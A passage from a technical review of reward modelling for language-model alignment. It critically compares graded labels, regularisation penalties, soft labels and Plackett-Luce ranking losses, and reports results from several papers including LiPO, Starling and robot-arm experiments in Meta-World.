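Joint training was clearly better, but the comparison may overstate its advantage. Two of the three fitted models did worse than the 14% accuracy expected from guessing at random among seven grades, probably because the team fitted the thresholds on the training pairs. A reward model that has partly memorised those pairs gives them wider reward gaps than it gives new pairs, so the fitted thresholds will be too far out for the test pairs. Fitting them on new pairs would have been a fairer test. Even on the training pairs, the best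 fitted model predicted only 29% of the grades exactly, compared with 60% for the jointly trained model, so joint training does store more information about grades in the rewards.

The team then corrupted the training labels in two ways. The first moved labels up or down by one grade at random. Even when every label was shifted, the RewardBench average was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. The second replaced labels with random grades, which lowered the average to 80.4% when it affected a quarter of the labels, 75.7% when it affected half, and 53.2%, close to guessing, when it affected all.

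The shifts were as likely to go up as down, so the paper's explanation for the first result, that thresholds absorb systematic errors by annotators, doesn't apply. A shift of one grade can turn "slightly better" into a tie or into "better", but it never reverses a preference, whereas a random grade reverses it three times in seven. The first result shows that benchmark accuracy barely depends on the exact grade, which is reassuring about careless annotators but weakens the case for collecting fine grades. The team didn't train a binary reward model on the same corrupted data, so the test can't show that the ordinal model tolerates noise better.

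These runs also give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. The score on RewardBench's Reasoning category was 72.6% with three quarters of the labels shifted and 88.1% with all of them shifted. More noise is unlikely to have caused this improvement, so it was probably due to chance.

### Smaller errors or a smaller scale

The symmetric ordinal model made fewer and smaller errors on RewardBench than a model trained on the same HelpSteer2 pairs with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. When a reward model scores the worse response higher, the error margin is the difference between the two scores. The plain model made 433 errors with a mean margin of 3.83, and the ordinal model made 282 with a mean margin of 0.50. The plain model's largest margins reached about 20, while the ordinal model's stayed below about 2.5. The paper concludes that the ordinal model errs mainly on ambiguous pairs and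 that this is critical for reinforcement learning.

The analysis does not normalise these reward gaps for the scale of each model's rewards. A penalty kept the ordinal model's rewards small, while the plain model's rewards were unconstrained. The mean and maximum gaps both shrank by a factor of about eight. Dividing all the plain model's rewards by eight would have the same effect without changing any rankings or correcting any errors, and it would shrink the correct gaps as much as the wrong ones.

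The smaller margins would still be useful for some purposes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 3.83 in the wrong direction means 98% confidence in the worse response, and a gap of 0.50 means 62%. But a developer could make the plain model less confident without any grades, by dividing its rewards after training. In reinforcement learning, dividing every reward by eight does not change the best policy if the developer also divides the weight of the KL penalty by eight. Whitening the rewards, as Meta did for Llama 2, also removes the difference in scale. The policy depends on how large the wrong gaps are relative to the correct ones, which the paper does not report.

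Rescaling changes no rankings, so it cannot explain the drop in errors from 433 to 282. The drop suggests that the ordinal model orders pairs better, although the comparison covers only one base model and one dataset. The count is also hard to match with the main results. On RewardBench's 2,985 comparisons, 282 errors give an accuracy of 90.6%, which is higher than the method's score in three of the four categories, so the two analyses may have used different checkpoints.

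The error margins of the ordinal model without its penalty, or of a plain model with some restraint on its rewards, would have helped to separate the two explanations. A comparison with soft labels would also have been useful, since they too use the grades to limit the gaps between rewards. Above all, *Beyond Binary Preferences* does not train a policy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, so its argument that smaller errors would protect a policy is a prediction.

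### Restraining rewards with binary pairs alone

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, tried to prevent extreme rewards without using grades, and they did train policies. A reward model computes its score by multiplying its final internal state, a long list of numbers, by the weights of its last layer. Those weights stay roughly the same size during training, so the Bradley-Terry loss widens the reward gaps largely by enlarging the internal states, whose sizes also become more uneven. Hong and colleagues argue that this unevenness makes the reward model unreliable on new data.

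Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds one term to the Bradley-Terry loss:

penalty = λ × (mean of all the rewards in the batch)²,

where the batch is the group of pairs in one training update. The term does not limit the gap within a pair. Scores of 10 and −10 have a mean of zero and incur no penalty, while scores of 10 and 0 incur one of 25λ. It stops the rewards from drifting to one side, which the Bradley-Terry loss allows because it depends only on differences. In the experiments, the internal states nevertheless became more even in size.

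To test robustness, the team labelled the data with a gold reward model and varied whether the prompts, and the language models that wrote the responses, were new to the reward model. The penalised reward model agreed best with the gold ranking in all four combinations. Removing the size of the internal states entirely worked poorly in all four, so a smaller scale is not always better.

Hong and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against each kind of reward model, using RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. The gold score rose at first in both runs, but in the second half of training it levelled off with the plain reward model and kept rising with the penalised one. This is direct evidence that a penalty on the reward model can delay the point at which a policy stops improving, without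 richer labels.

The gain was smaller in a more realistic setting, with 8-billion-parameter reward models and a widely used preference dataset. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers and the score corrects for length, the policy's win rate was 8.41% with the plain reward model and 9.02% with the penalised one. The "7%" in the abstract is the relative increase. The change in length was clearer, with answers 39% shorter under the penalised reward model.

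Raising λ from 0 to 0.01 also increased the reward model's accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench from 47.8% to 55.7% but reduced it on the easy part from 88.4% to 81.9%, leaving the total at 70%. The symmetric ordinal loss had a similar effect on the Llama model trained on HelpSteer2, raising hard accuracy from 36.3% to 48.7% and lowering easy accuracy from 90.8% to 79.8% compared with a margin. This suggests that restraint may explain part of the ordinal loss's effect, although the other base models did not show the same trade-off consistently.

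Penalties of this kind are not always used in practice. *BaseReward* (2025), a recipe for reward models that judge answers about images as well as text, tested one that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero, but left it out of the default settings.

### Grades as shares of the population

Ordinal regression learns what the grades mean. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, instead give each grade a meaning in advance and prove that graded labels then have a statistical advantage. They convert a grade into a number z between 0 and 1 and use it as a soft label:

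loss = −z log σ(s) − (1 − z) log σ(−s).

A binary label has z = 1 or z = 0, which gives the Bradley-Terry loss. For any value in between, the loss is lowest at a finite reward gap, log(z / (1 − z)). If "slightly better" is assigned z = 0.75, the best gap is about 1.1, the same gap that a three-to-one split among annotators would produce.

The proof's one assumption is that the average label for each pair equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. Individual annotators can be wrong as long as their errors cancel out. Liu and colleagues compare this to a contest Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

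Under this assumption, a binary label is a noisy version of a graded one. If 75% of people prefer A to B, a binary label favors A three times in four, while an annotator who chooses "slightly better" records 0.75 directly. Liu and colleagues show that both kinds of label have the same expected loss, so with unlimited data they would lead to the same reward model. This fits Meta's observation that margins helped less as its dataset grew.

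The advantage appears when data is limited. The proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee that performance on the training data will carry over to new data. Graded labels never have a higher complexity than binary ones, because averaging over the random part of a label cannot make noise easier to fit. But the theorem doesn't establish how many binary labels one graded label is worth, and under the theorem the number could be just one.

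The assumption is also demanding, because strength of preference is different from agreement between people. If two answers are identical except for a small spelling mistake in one, almost everyone would prefer the clean copy, but only slightly. A label of 0.75 would wrongly imply that a quarter of people prefer the copy with the mistake. Liu and colleagues propose changing the instructions so that annotators choose "slightly better" when they think 75% of people would prefer that response. This makes the label consistent with the theory, but it asks annotators to predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own.

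A reward model with 27 billion parameters produced the labels in their experiments, so the experiments do not test whether people can do this. They turned the model's reward gaps into probabilities and drew labels from them so that the assumption held by construction. They then trained two small reward models, five times for each kind of label. The figures are percentage accuracies on RewardBench.

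| Labels | Llama, 1 billion | Gemma, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels (0, 0.5, 1) | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five levels (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1) | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Exact probability | 81.9 | 87.0 |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle level, and five levels improved little on three. The way the team sampled the labels helps explain this. They flattened the preference probabilities so that many pairs lay between 0.6 and 0.7. For a pair at 0.65, a binary label favours the wrong response 35% of the time. A three-level label is 0.5 in 70% of draws and 1 in the rest, so it never favours the wrong response. Only the binary reward models had to learn from many reversed preferences.

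On held-out pairs from the training dataset, scores for the different kinds of label were within one percentage point of each other. The advantage of finer labels on RewardBench shrank when the team switched to a hinge loss, which stops falling once the reward gap reaches a set size. With this loss, the Llama model scored 75.8% using binary labels, 76.6% using five levels and 78.0% using exact probabilities. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy either.

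Soft labels did less well with real human grades. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, they had the lowest average score of the six losses on both benchmarks. The probabilities in that paper were hand-picked rather than taken from annotators' estimates of agreement.

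## Ranking whole lists of responses with the Plackett-Luce model

A ranking covers more responses than a graded comparison, which records more detail about two. An annotator who orders four answers to one prompt provides six pairwise comparisons while reading the prompt only once. Developers can split the ranking into pairs and train with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, or fit the whole order with the Plackett-Luce model. In theory, fitting the whole order uses the data better, but the advantage is small, and it disappears or reverses when annotators' rankings violate the model's assumptions.

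### InstructGPT's rankings

InstructGPT, the immediate forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from rankings. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI describe the method in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. Annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. The team then split each ranking into all its pairs, a step known as rank breaking, and used the loss

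loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum over all pairs of log σ(r(better) − r(worse)).

Shuffling the pairs from all prompts into one large dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data. In a list of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs, so the model was trained on the same text eight times and could memorise it. The team therefore put all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch, so that the model processed each response once and a single update used all its comparisons. This stopped the overfitting and raised accuracy on held-out comparisons. It also reduced computation, since nine responses need nine forward passes, while 36 separate pairs would need 72. Dividing the loss by the number of pairs keeps a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

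*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that ranking five responses is faster than judging all ten pairs separately, while the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that rankings burden annotators more than pairs do. Both claims are plausible, because ranking a list takes longer than comparing one pair but less time than comparing every pair in the list.

### Ranking as repeated choice

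The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response in the list, then the best of those left, and continues until only one remains. As in the Bradley-Terry model, each response has a strength of e raised to its reward. The chance of picking a response is its strength divided by the total strength of the responses still available.

Take three of the answers about winter: A (the full explanation), B (the correct single sentence) and D (the false answer). The probability that an annotator ranks them in that order is

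P(A, B, D) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(D)) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(D)).

The last choice has only one option, so its probability is 1. For K responses in the order y₁, y₂, …, y_K, the same reasoning gives

P = product over k from 1 to K of e^r(y_k) / (e^r(y_k) + e^r(y_k+1) + … + e^r(y_K)),

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this product. With two responses there is a single real choice, and its probability is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), which is the Bradley-Terry model. The reward model itself doesn't change. It still scores each response separately, unlike systems that read a group of responses and score them jointly.

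If the reward model gives A, B and D rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the annotator ranks them in that order, the chance of picking A first is 0.665 and the chance of then picking B is 0.731. The ranking therefore has a probability of 0.486 and a loss of 0.721. Rank breaking instead splits the ranking into three pairs. Two have a reward gap of 1 and a loss of 0.313 each, and the third has a gap of 2 and a loss of 0.127, for a total of 0.753. The two totals are close, but their gradients distribute the next update differently.

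| | Whole ranking | Three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.721 | 0.753 |
| A | up 0.33 | up 0.39 |
| B | up 0.02 | 0 |
| D | down 0.36 | down 0.39 |

With pairs, B's win over D and its loss to A cancel exactly. With the whole ranking, losing the first choice to A pushes B down by 0.24 and winning the second pushes it up by 0.27, so B rises slightly.

The Plackett-Luce loss also treats the two ends of a list differently. The top response takes part in only one choice, so the upward push on it can never exceed 1, however low its reward. The bottom response loses every choice, so in a list of nine the downward pushes on it can add up to almost 8. If the rewards in the example were reversed (0 for A, 1 for B, 2 for D), the loss on the whole ranking would push A up by 0.91 and D down by 1.40, while the loss on the three pairs would push A up and D down by 1.61 each. The asymmetry comes from the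 assumption that annotators rank from the top down. If they began by rejecting the worst response, the larger push would be on the best one.

### Rankings do not fix an absolute scale

Listwise models, like Bradley-Terry models, learn only differences in reward. Adding 100 to every reward multiplies each numerator and denominator in the formula above by e^100, which cancels, so the probability of the ranking stays the same. A ranking therefore cannot show whether all the responses are good or all are bad. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* wrongly states that listwise models, unlike Bradley-Terry models, "learn absolute reward scale", which would matter a great deal for reinforcement learning if it were true.

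DPO depends on this cancellation. The reward implied by a DPO policy includes a term that is impractical to compute but is the same for every response to a prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, shows that this term cancels in the Plackett-Luce loss, as it does in the pairwise loss.

A single ranking doesn't show how large the gaps between rewards are. A ranking of A, B and D looks the same whether B is almost as good as A or almost as bad as D. Disagreement between annotators over repeated rankings does reveal the size of the gaps, but so does disagreement over repeated pairwise comparisons.

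To fix a zero, the developer needs an anchor, a reference item whose score is set in advance. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds an anchor with a score of 0 to the end of each Plackett-Luce list. But the other items in each list are comparisons between two responses, ordered by how strongly an annotator preferred one to the other. The anchor therefore marks no preference between two responses, and the responses themselves still have no natural zero.

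### How much more a ranking is worth

Rank breaking wrongly treats the pairs from one list as independent. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, separately drawn labels for the three pairs would contradict each other about one time in eight, for instance with A preferred to B, B to D and D to A. A ranking cannot contain such a contradiction, so its pairs contain less information than the same number of separate comparisons.

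The resulting rewards are still correct on average. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the chance that A ranks above B is the same whatever else is in the list, so each pair on its own follows the Bradley-Terry model. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that both methods converge on the true rewards as data grows, assuming that rewards are a weighted sum of known features. It also shows that the full likelihood has the smaller error on large datasets. Maximizing the full likelihood gives the maximum likelihood estimator for rankings, and no loss that uses a product of pairwise probabilities instead can be more precise.

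Their theorem gives a formula for each method's variance but not the size of the difference. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the responses in a list are equally good and the reward model can score each one freely. The formulas then give the number of independent comparisons, each between two responses drawn at random from the list, that would be as informative as one ranking.

| Responses ranked | Pairs implied | Worth with the full likelihood | Worth with rank breaking |
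|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 21 | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

A ranking of nine responses is thus worth about 12 comparisons, far fewer than the 36 pairs it contains. Rank breaking keeps most of this value. Switching to the full likelihood adds 6% for lists of four and 14% for lists of nine, which a team could match by collecting slightly more data. In simulations by Zhu and colleagues, the full likelihood also gave a smaller error than rank breaking, and the gap was wider for lists of nine than for lists of four. Their simulated annotators followed the Plackett-Luce model exactly, but real annotators may not.

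With limited data the theory was less clear. The error bound that Zhu and colleagues proved for the full likelihood gets worse as lists grow, which would mean that more information hurts. They attributed this to a loose proof. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a bound that improves with longer lists. Their algorithm chooses which responses to show the annotator, favouring sets whose rewards it is most uncertain about. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most about

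d / √(T × K),

where d is the number of features, T the number of lists and K the number of responses in each. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than about d / (K√T), so longer lists might help more than their own bound guarantees.

The bound is the same for 100 ranked lists of eight responses as for 400 ranked pairs. Annotators read 800 responses either way, so the bound guarantees that longer lists need fewer prompts, but not less reading. The table above suggests that they also reduce reading, but only by a constant factor. Ranking nine responses together is worth 12.3 comparisons, whereas splitting them into separate pairs would give 4.5.

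Lee and colleagues tried both losses and found that rank breaking performed better in their experiments. The efficiency theorem would suggest the opposite, but the two results do not strictly conflict, because the theorem holds only for large datasets and only if annotators choose as the model says. Rank breaking also took less computation overall. To choose the next set of responses under the Plackett-Luce loss, their algorithm has to average over the rankings an annotator might give, while with pairs it can calculate the uncertainty exactly. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which compares the two losses on simulated control tasks, notes that rank breaking keeps the data but discards its joint structure.

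Zhu, Jiao and colleagues at Berkeley released Starling, the best-known reward model trained on whole rankings, in late 2023. GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each of about 183,000 prompts, and the group fitted a 7-billion-parameter reward model to these rankings with the Plackett-Luce likelihood, which it calls the K-wise loss. The group reported that reward models trained this way outperformed those trained on pairs. Reinforcement learning against the reward model raised a chat model's score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades, from 7.8 to 8.1. But GPT-4 had also supplied the rankings. If it favours long answers, for example, the reward model would learn to score them highly and they would also score highly on MT-Bench, so the improvement is weak evidence against reward hacking.

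### Near-duplicates and careless lower ranks

The Plackett-Luce model assumes that the relative chance of picking A or B does not depend on what else is in the list. Near-duplicates break this assumption. Economists usually illustrate the problem with commuters who choose between driving and taking a red bus. If the city adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, it should draw riders from the red bus and leave the number of drivers unchanged, but the model predicts that it will draw people from both.

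In the winter example, B and C give the same explanation in different words. Suppose half the annotators prefer the detail of A and half prefer the brevity of B, so that A and B deserve equal rewards. With C in the list, half the annotators put A first and the other half put it last, and everyone orders B and C at random. The rankings ABC, ACB, BCA and CBA are then equally common. The three ways of learning from them give A different rewards, measured relative to B and C:

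- Looking only at first choices, A wins half the time and B and C a quarter each. The fit puts A 0.69 above the others.
- The full Plackett-Luce likelihood also counts the second choices, in which C always beats A once B has gone. This outweighs the effect of the first choices and puts A 0.25 below the others.
- In the implied pairs, A beats B exactly half the time and C exactly half the time. Rank breaking puts all three level, which is the right answer.

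Near-duplicates are probably common in practice, because developers often sample the whole list from a single policy. The example gives one possible reason for rank breaking to do better on real data, even though it is less efficient when the model holds. Some choice models allow for similar options, such as the nested logit model, which lets the random part of an annotator's judgment be correlated across related responses. Using such a model would require deciding which responses are related.

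Annotators may also rank the lower half of a list carelessly. Picking the best of nine answers is fairly easy, but deciding which of two poor ones comes seventh takes effort and seems to matter little. Zhu and colleagues restrict their analysis to short lists for this reason, citing advice that people should compare no more than seven options, which is fewer than in the longest InstructGPT lists. The Plackett-Luce model doesn't account for fatigue. It treats two responses with a given reward gap as equally hard to tell apart at the top and bottom of the list, so careless rankings at the bottom make it underestimate real differences among bad responses. Those differences can matter in reinforcement learning, because a policy that starts with poor answers has to learn which are less bad.

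### Losses that favour the top of the list

A simple remedy for noisy lower ranks is to ignore them. A best-of-list loss keeps only the first factor of the Plackett-Luce product:

loss = −log( e^r(best) / sum over the list of e^r ).

This is a softmax loss, the standard loss for picking one class out of several. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and D, the loss is 0.408. It pushes A up by 0.33, B down by 0.24 and D down by 0.09. B is pushed down more than D because its reward is higher, and how B and D are ranked against each other has no effect. A top-k loss keeps the first k factors and drops the rest.

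Most direct comparisons of such losses, including *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024), train a policy without a separate reward model. In *LiPO*, as in DPO, a response's score depended on how much more probable it was under the policy than under the starting model. The 770-million-parameter starting model wrote eight responses to each prompt. An 11-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences compared every pair, and each response's label was its average chance of winning.

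The team then trained policies with several losses on the same lists. One was the plain logistic loss on all pairs, and another was the Plackett-Luce likelihood. A third was a softmax loss that divides its target among all the responses in proportion to their labels. The fourth, the lambda loss, comes from research on search engines. It multiplies the loss on each pair by

|2^label(i) − 2^label(j)| × |1/log(1 + rank(i)) − 1/log(1 + rank(j))|,

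where the ranks come from the policy's current scores. The first factor gives more weight to pairs that differ clearly in quality. The second gives more weight to mistakes near the top. For the same difference in labels, a pair in first and second place counts 2.8 times as much as a pair in second and third.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which another language model preferred the policy's response to the dataset's reference response. The margins of error are about one percentage point.

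| Loss | Reddit summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over labels | 58.6 | 28.9 |
| All pairs | 67.1 | 44.8 |
| Plackett-Luce | 67.1 | 43.3 |
| Lambda | 68.3 | 47.9 |

Fitting the whole ranking did no better than splitting it, and the softmax loss was clearly worse. Liu and colleagues explain that the softmax loss suits data with a single clear winner, such as clicks on search results, rather than lists of similarly plausible responses. It also favors small gaps between scores. If the best response has a label of 0.7 and the worst 0.3, the loss is lowest when their scores differ by only 0.85.

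The lambda loss did best. In a human evaluation, raters chose its summaries 40% of the time, against 19% for all pairs and 16% for Plackett-Luce. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, its lead over all pairs stayed about the same on summaries, at 1.4 points, but fell from 3.1 points to 1.0 on dialogue. The lambda loss was the only one that kept improving as lists grew longer.

But the lambda and softmax losses use more information than the other losses. Labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 give the same ranking as labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, and only these two losses treat the lists differently. The lambda loss's advantage may therefore come partly from the grades in the labels and not from the ranking. In a test on human rankings without grades, the lambda loss scored 27.1%, all pairs 25.5% and Plackett-Luce 23.5%. With only 155 test prompts, the lead over all pairs amounts to two or three prompts.

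In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) reached a different result on rank breaking. They sampled lists of responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had a reward model rank them, and trained policies on the best response or the top two. They used both the Plackett-Luce model and a Mallows model, in which an annotator's choice depends on the order of the responses but not on the gaps between them, so a clearly better response and a slightly better one have the same chance of winning a pair. The figures are percentage win rates, as judged by a language model.

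| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
| DPO on all pairs implied by the top two | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| Plackett-Luce, best only | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 |
| Plackett-Luce, top two | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| Mallows, pairs | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Mallows, top two | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |

With the same top-two rankings, the Plackett-Luce loss beat rank breaking by 6 to 9 points, and rank breaking did worse than ordinary DPO. In *LiPO*, by contrast, the Plackett-Luce loss and rank breaking were about equal. If the implied pairs were used as separate training examples, the repeated responses could have caused overfitting, which InstructGPT's developers avoided by keeping pairs together, but this is only a guess.

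The choice model mattered at least as much as the amount of feedback. On both uncorrected measures, the Mallows model trained on pairs scored slightly higher than the Plackett-Luce model trained on the top two. Tang and Feng suggest that ignoring the size of the gaps between scores makes training more robust to noise. In their smoothed version of the loss, the gradient is largest when two responses have similar scores and almost vanishes when the policy strongly favours the response labelled worse. A mislabelled pair therefore has little influence, but the loss also does little to correct the policy when the label is right and the policy is badly wrong.

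Longer responses explain much of the improvement. The Mallows model with top-two feedback beat ordinary DPO by 12.8 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, but by only 0.7 after correction for length. The Plackett-Luce models' gains of 7 to 8 points disappeared after the same correction. A reward model ranked the responses, so richer feedback may have taught the policies more of that model's bias toward longer answers.

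Ranking more of the list did not help much. With five responses and the Mallows model, the uncorrected win rate was 51.2% when only the best response was identified, 53.0% when the top two were ranked, 52.6% for the top three and 51.1% for the full order. These differences are close to the standard error of 1.7 points. Tang and Feng suggest that distinguishing the lower responses adds noise. The annotator here was a reward model. Human annotators get tired, so their rankings might stop adding useful information even sooner.

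### Rankings and the policy's choice

Neither *LiPO* nor *Beyond Pairwise* tests whether a reward model trained on rankings works well when used for reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues analyse a version of that question by studying a policy that always gives the response with the highest learned reward. They find that this policy can fail however much data the reward model was trained on.

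The counterexample has four responses and two traits. One trait could be an overconfident tone that lowers true quality by 1, and the other a helpful example that raises it by 0.1.

| Response | Overconfident tone | Helpful example | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.1 |

The dataset compares responses 1 and 2 many times but responses 2 and 3 only once. Only that comparison tests the tone, and the annotator gets it wrong 27% of the time. When this happens, the reward model learns that overconfidence is good, and the policy chooses response 1 or 2 over response 4, losing at least 1 in true reward. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 never correct the mistake. Accuracy on held-out pairs wouldn't reveal it either, because nearly all of those pairs would also compare responses 1 and 2.

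Zhu and colleagues propose pessimism, which lowers a response's score according to how poorly the comparisons cover its traits. The penalty on an overconfident tone is then large, so the policy avoids it, and the shortfall shrinks towards zero as the data grows. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic policy improved steadily while the greedy one did not. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty in reinforcement learning as a rough form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy near responses like those in the data. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, though, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

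The counterexample uses pairs, but Zhu and colleagues note that it also applies to rankings, since a pair is a list of two. A longer list helps if its responses differ in the right ways. An annotator who ranked all four responses each time would judge the tone in every ranking, so one mistake would no longer matter. Pairs drawn from all four responses would also work, but less efficiently. The protection comes from the variety of the responses, so a list of nine overconfident answers would not help.

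In *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) argue more directly that longer rankings improve robustness. They study how a small change in one preference alters the model's prediction for another. Suppose the data shows that people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability 0.99, and response 2 to response 3 with probability 0.02. If one reward model learns 0.9801 for the first preference and another learns 0.9999, both are within about 1% of the data. But the first model gives response 1 a 50% chance of being preferred to response 3, and the second gives it a 99.5% chance. (The paper prints 96%, which does not match its formula.) The predictions differ this much because nearly equal probabilities close to 1 can correspond to very different reward gaps, here 3.9 and 9.2. Bradley-Terry training tends to produce such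 near-certain predictions when each pair has only one label.

They checked the effect by using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on made-up preferences between dogs, cats and birds. They fixed one preference at 99%, varied another, and left the third pair out of the dataset. The model's preference on the missing pair swung from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in the data, although some of the swings occurred where the theory did not predict them.

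Xu and Kankanhalli then prove that Plackett-Luce models with three or more responses are sensitive over a smaller range of probabilities than the Bradley-Terry model, and conclude that longer rankings are more robust. But the theorem compares the probability of an entire ranking with that of a single pair. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so the probability of any one order is usually tiny and has little room to change. A policy depends on the rewards of individual responses, and for the same rewards the two models give every pair the same probability, so their predictions for pairs are equally sensitive.

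## Richer labels tested on control tasks with a known true reward

In a simulated control task, such as opening a drawer with a robot arm, the simulator calculates the true reward at every step, whereas judging a trained language policy requires people or a gold reward model. Researchers can hide this reward, train a reward model on preferences, train a policy against that reward model, and measure how often the policy succeeds. They can also train a second policy on the true reward. If the second policy succeeds where the first fails, the learned reward is at fault, not the task or the learning algorithm.

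In these experiments, the reward model scores camera images or short segments of movement instead of written responses.

### Whole rankings and pairs on a robot arm

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* tested rankings on three tasks from Meta-World, a robot arm simulator: opening a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button. The policy started without any skills. In each of 182 rounds it made one attempt, and images of it went into a pool. GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model (a language model that also reads images), then judged a random sample from the pool by how close each image was to the goal. The team retrained the reward model on all the judgments so far and used it to update the policy.

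Each round included four sets of judgments, in one of four forms:

- **Plackett-Luce:** GPT-5.6 Luna ranks three, four or five images, and the reward model fits the whole ranking.
- **Split rankings:** GPT-5.6 Luna ranks images in the same way, but the team splits each ranking into its pairs and uses the Bradley-Terry loss.
- **Single pairs:** GPT-5.6 Luna picks the better of two images.
- **RL-VLM-F:** In this earlier method, GPT-5.6 Luna first describes and compares two images, then picks one in a second query.

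Comparing Plackett-Luce with split rankings isolates the effect of the loss, because both use rankings of the same length from the same number of queries, although the images differ because each policy fills its own pool. Comparing rankings with single pairs also changes the amount of information. Four rankings of five images cover 20 images and imply 40 pairs, whereas four single pairs cover eight images.

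The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs, with standard errors.

| Training | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, 3 images | 74 ± 11 | 40 ± 16 | 22 ± 6 |
| Plackett-Luce, 4 images | 86 ± 4 | 48 ± 19 | 41 ± 18 |
| Plackett-Luce, 5 images | 81 ± 10 | 54 ± 13 | 26 ± 6 |
| Split rankings, 3 images | 83 ± 3 | 44 ± 19 | 36 ± 13 |
| Split rankings, 4 images | 84 ± 9 | 52 ± 16 | 45 ± 8 |
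| Split rankings, 5 images | 89 ± 7 | 47 ± 22 | 7 ± 4 |
| Single pairs | 89 ± 5 | 39 ± 21 | 38 ± 16 |
| RL-VLM-F | 92 ± 5 | 39 ± 16 | 28 ± 12 |
| True reward | 86 ± 10 | 100 ± 0 | 88 ± 8 |

The choice of loss made no detectable difference. Splitting the rankings did better in six of the nine matched comparisons, with an average success rate of 54% against 52% for Plackett-Luce. The largest gap was on the button task with five images, where Plackett-Luce scored 26% and split rankings 7%. That gap would be significant on its own (p = 0.045), but not after correcting for nine comparisons (p = 0.41).

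The team emphasises that on every task, at least one Plackett-Luce ranking size was competitive with the other methods. But Plackett-Luce had three chances to do well, while single pairs and RL-VLM-F had one each. If all three sizes were equally good and each average had a standard error of 15 points, the best of the three would overstate the true success rate by about 13 points on average. That is close to the 15-point gap between Plackett-Luce's best result and single pairs on the door task.

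Its best result, 86% on the drawer task, is below those of both pairwise methods. It equals the score of the policy trained on the true reward, but that policy's score averaged one run at 45% with four at 90% or more. The drawer task is probably too easy to separate the methods. On the other two tasks, policies trained on the true reward succeeded 100% and 88% of the time, while those trained on learned rewards reached at most 54% and 45%. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from errors that all the learned rewards share, whatever the form of the labels.

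The team also tried a single ranking of three images per round on the drawer task. This took 182 queries per run, compared with 728 for single pairs and 1,456 for RL-VLM-F. Success fell to 49% with Plackett-Luce and 55% with split rankings, compared with 89% and 92% for the pairwise methods. The differences were not statistically significant, but runs ranged from 0% to 100%, and five runs this variable are too few to show that one ranking can replace four pairs.

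Choosing images from different stages of the task had a larger effect. In three matched runs with one ranking per round, it raised success from 27% to 93%. Ranking three images that all show a closed drawer gives the reward model very little information.

### Lists built from ordinary comparisons

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, found a much larger benefit from lists on Meta-World, with annotators comparing only two segments of movement at a time. Their method, LiRE, uses binary search to insert each new segment into a sorted list. The annotator compares the new segment with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the better or worse half, and so on until the new segment has a place. Segments judged equal share a place. Adding a segment to a list with 15 places takes about four comparisons.

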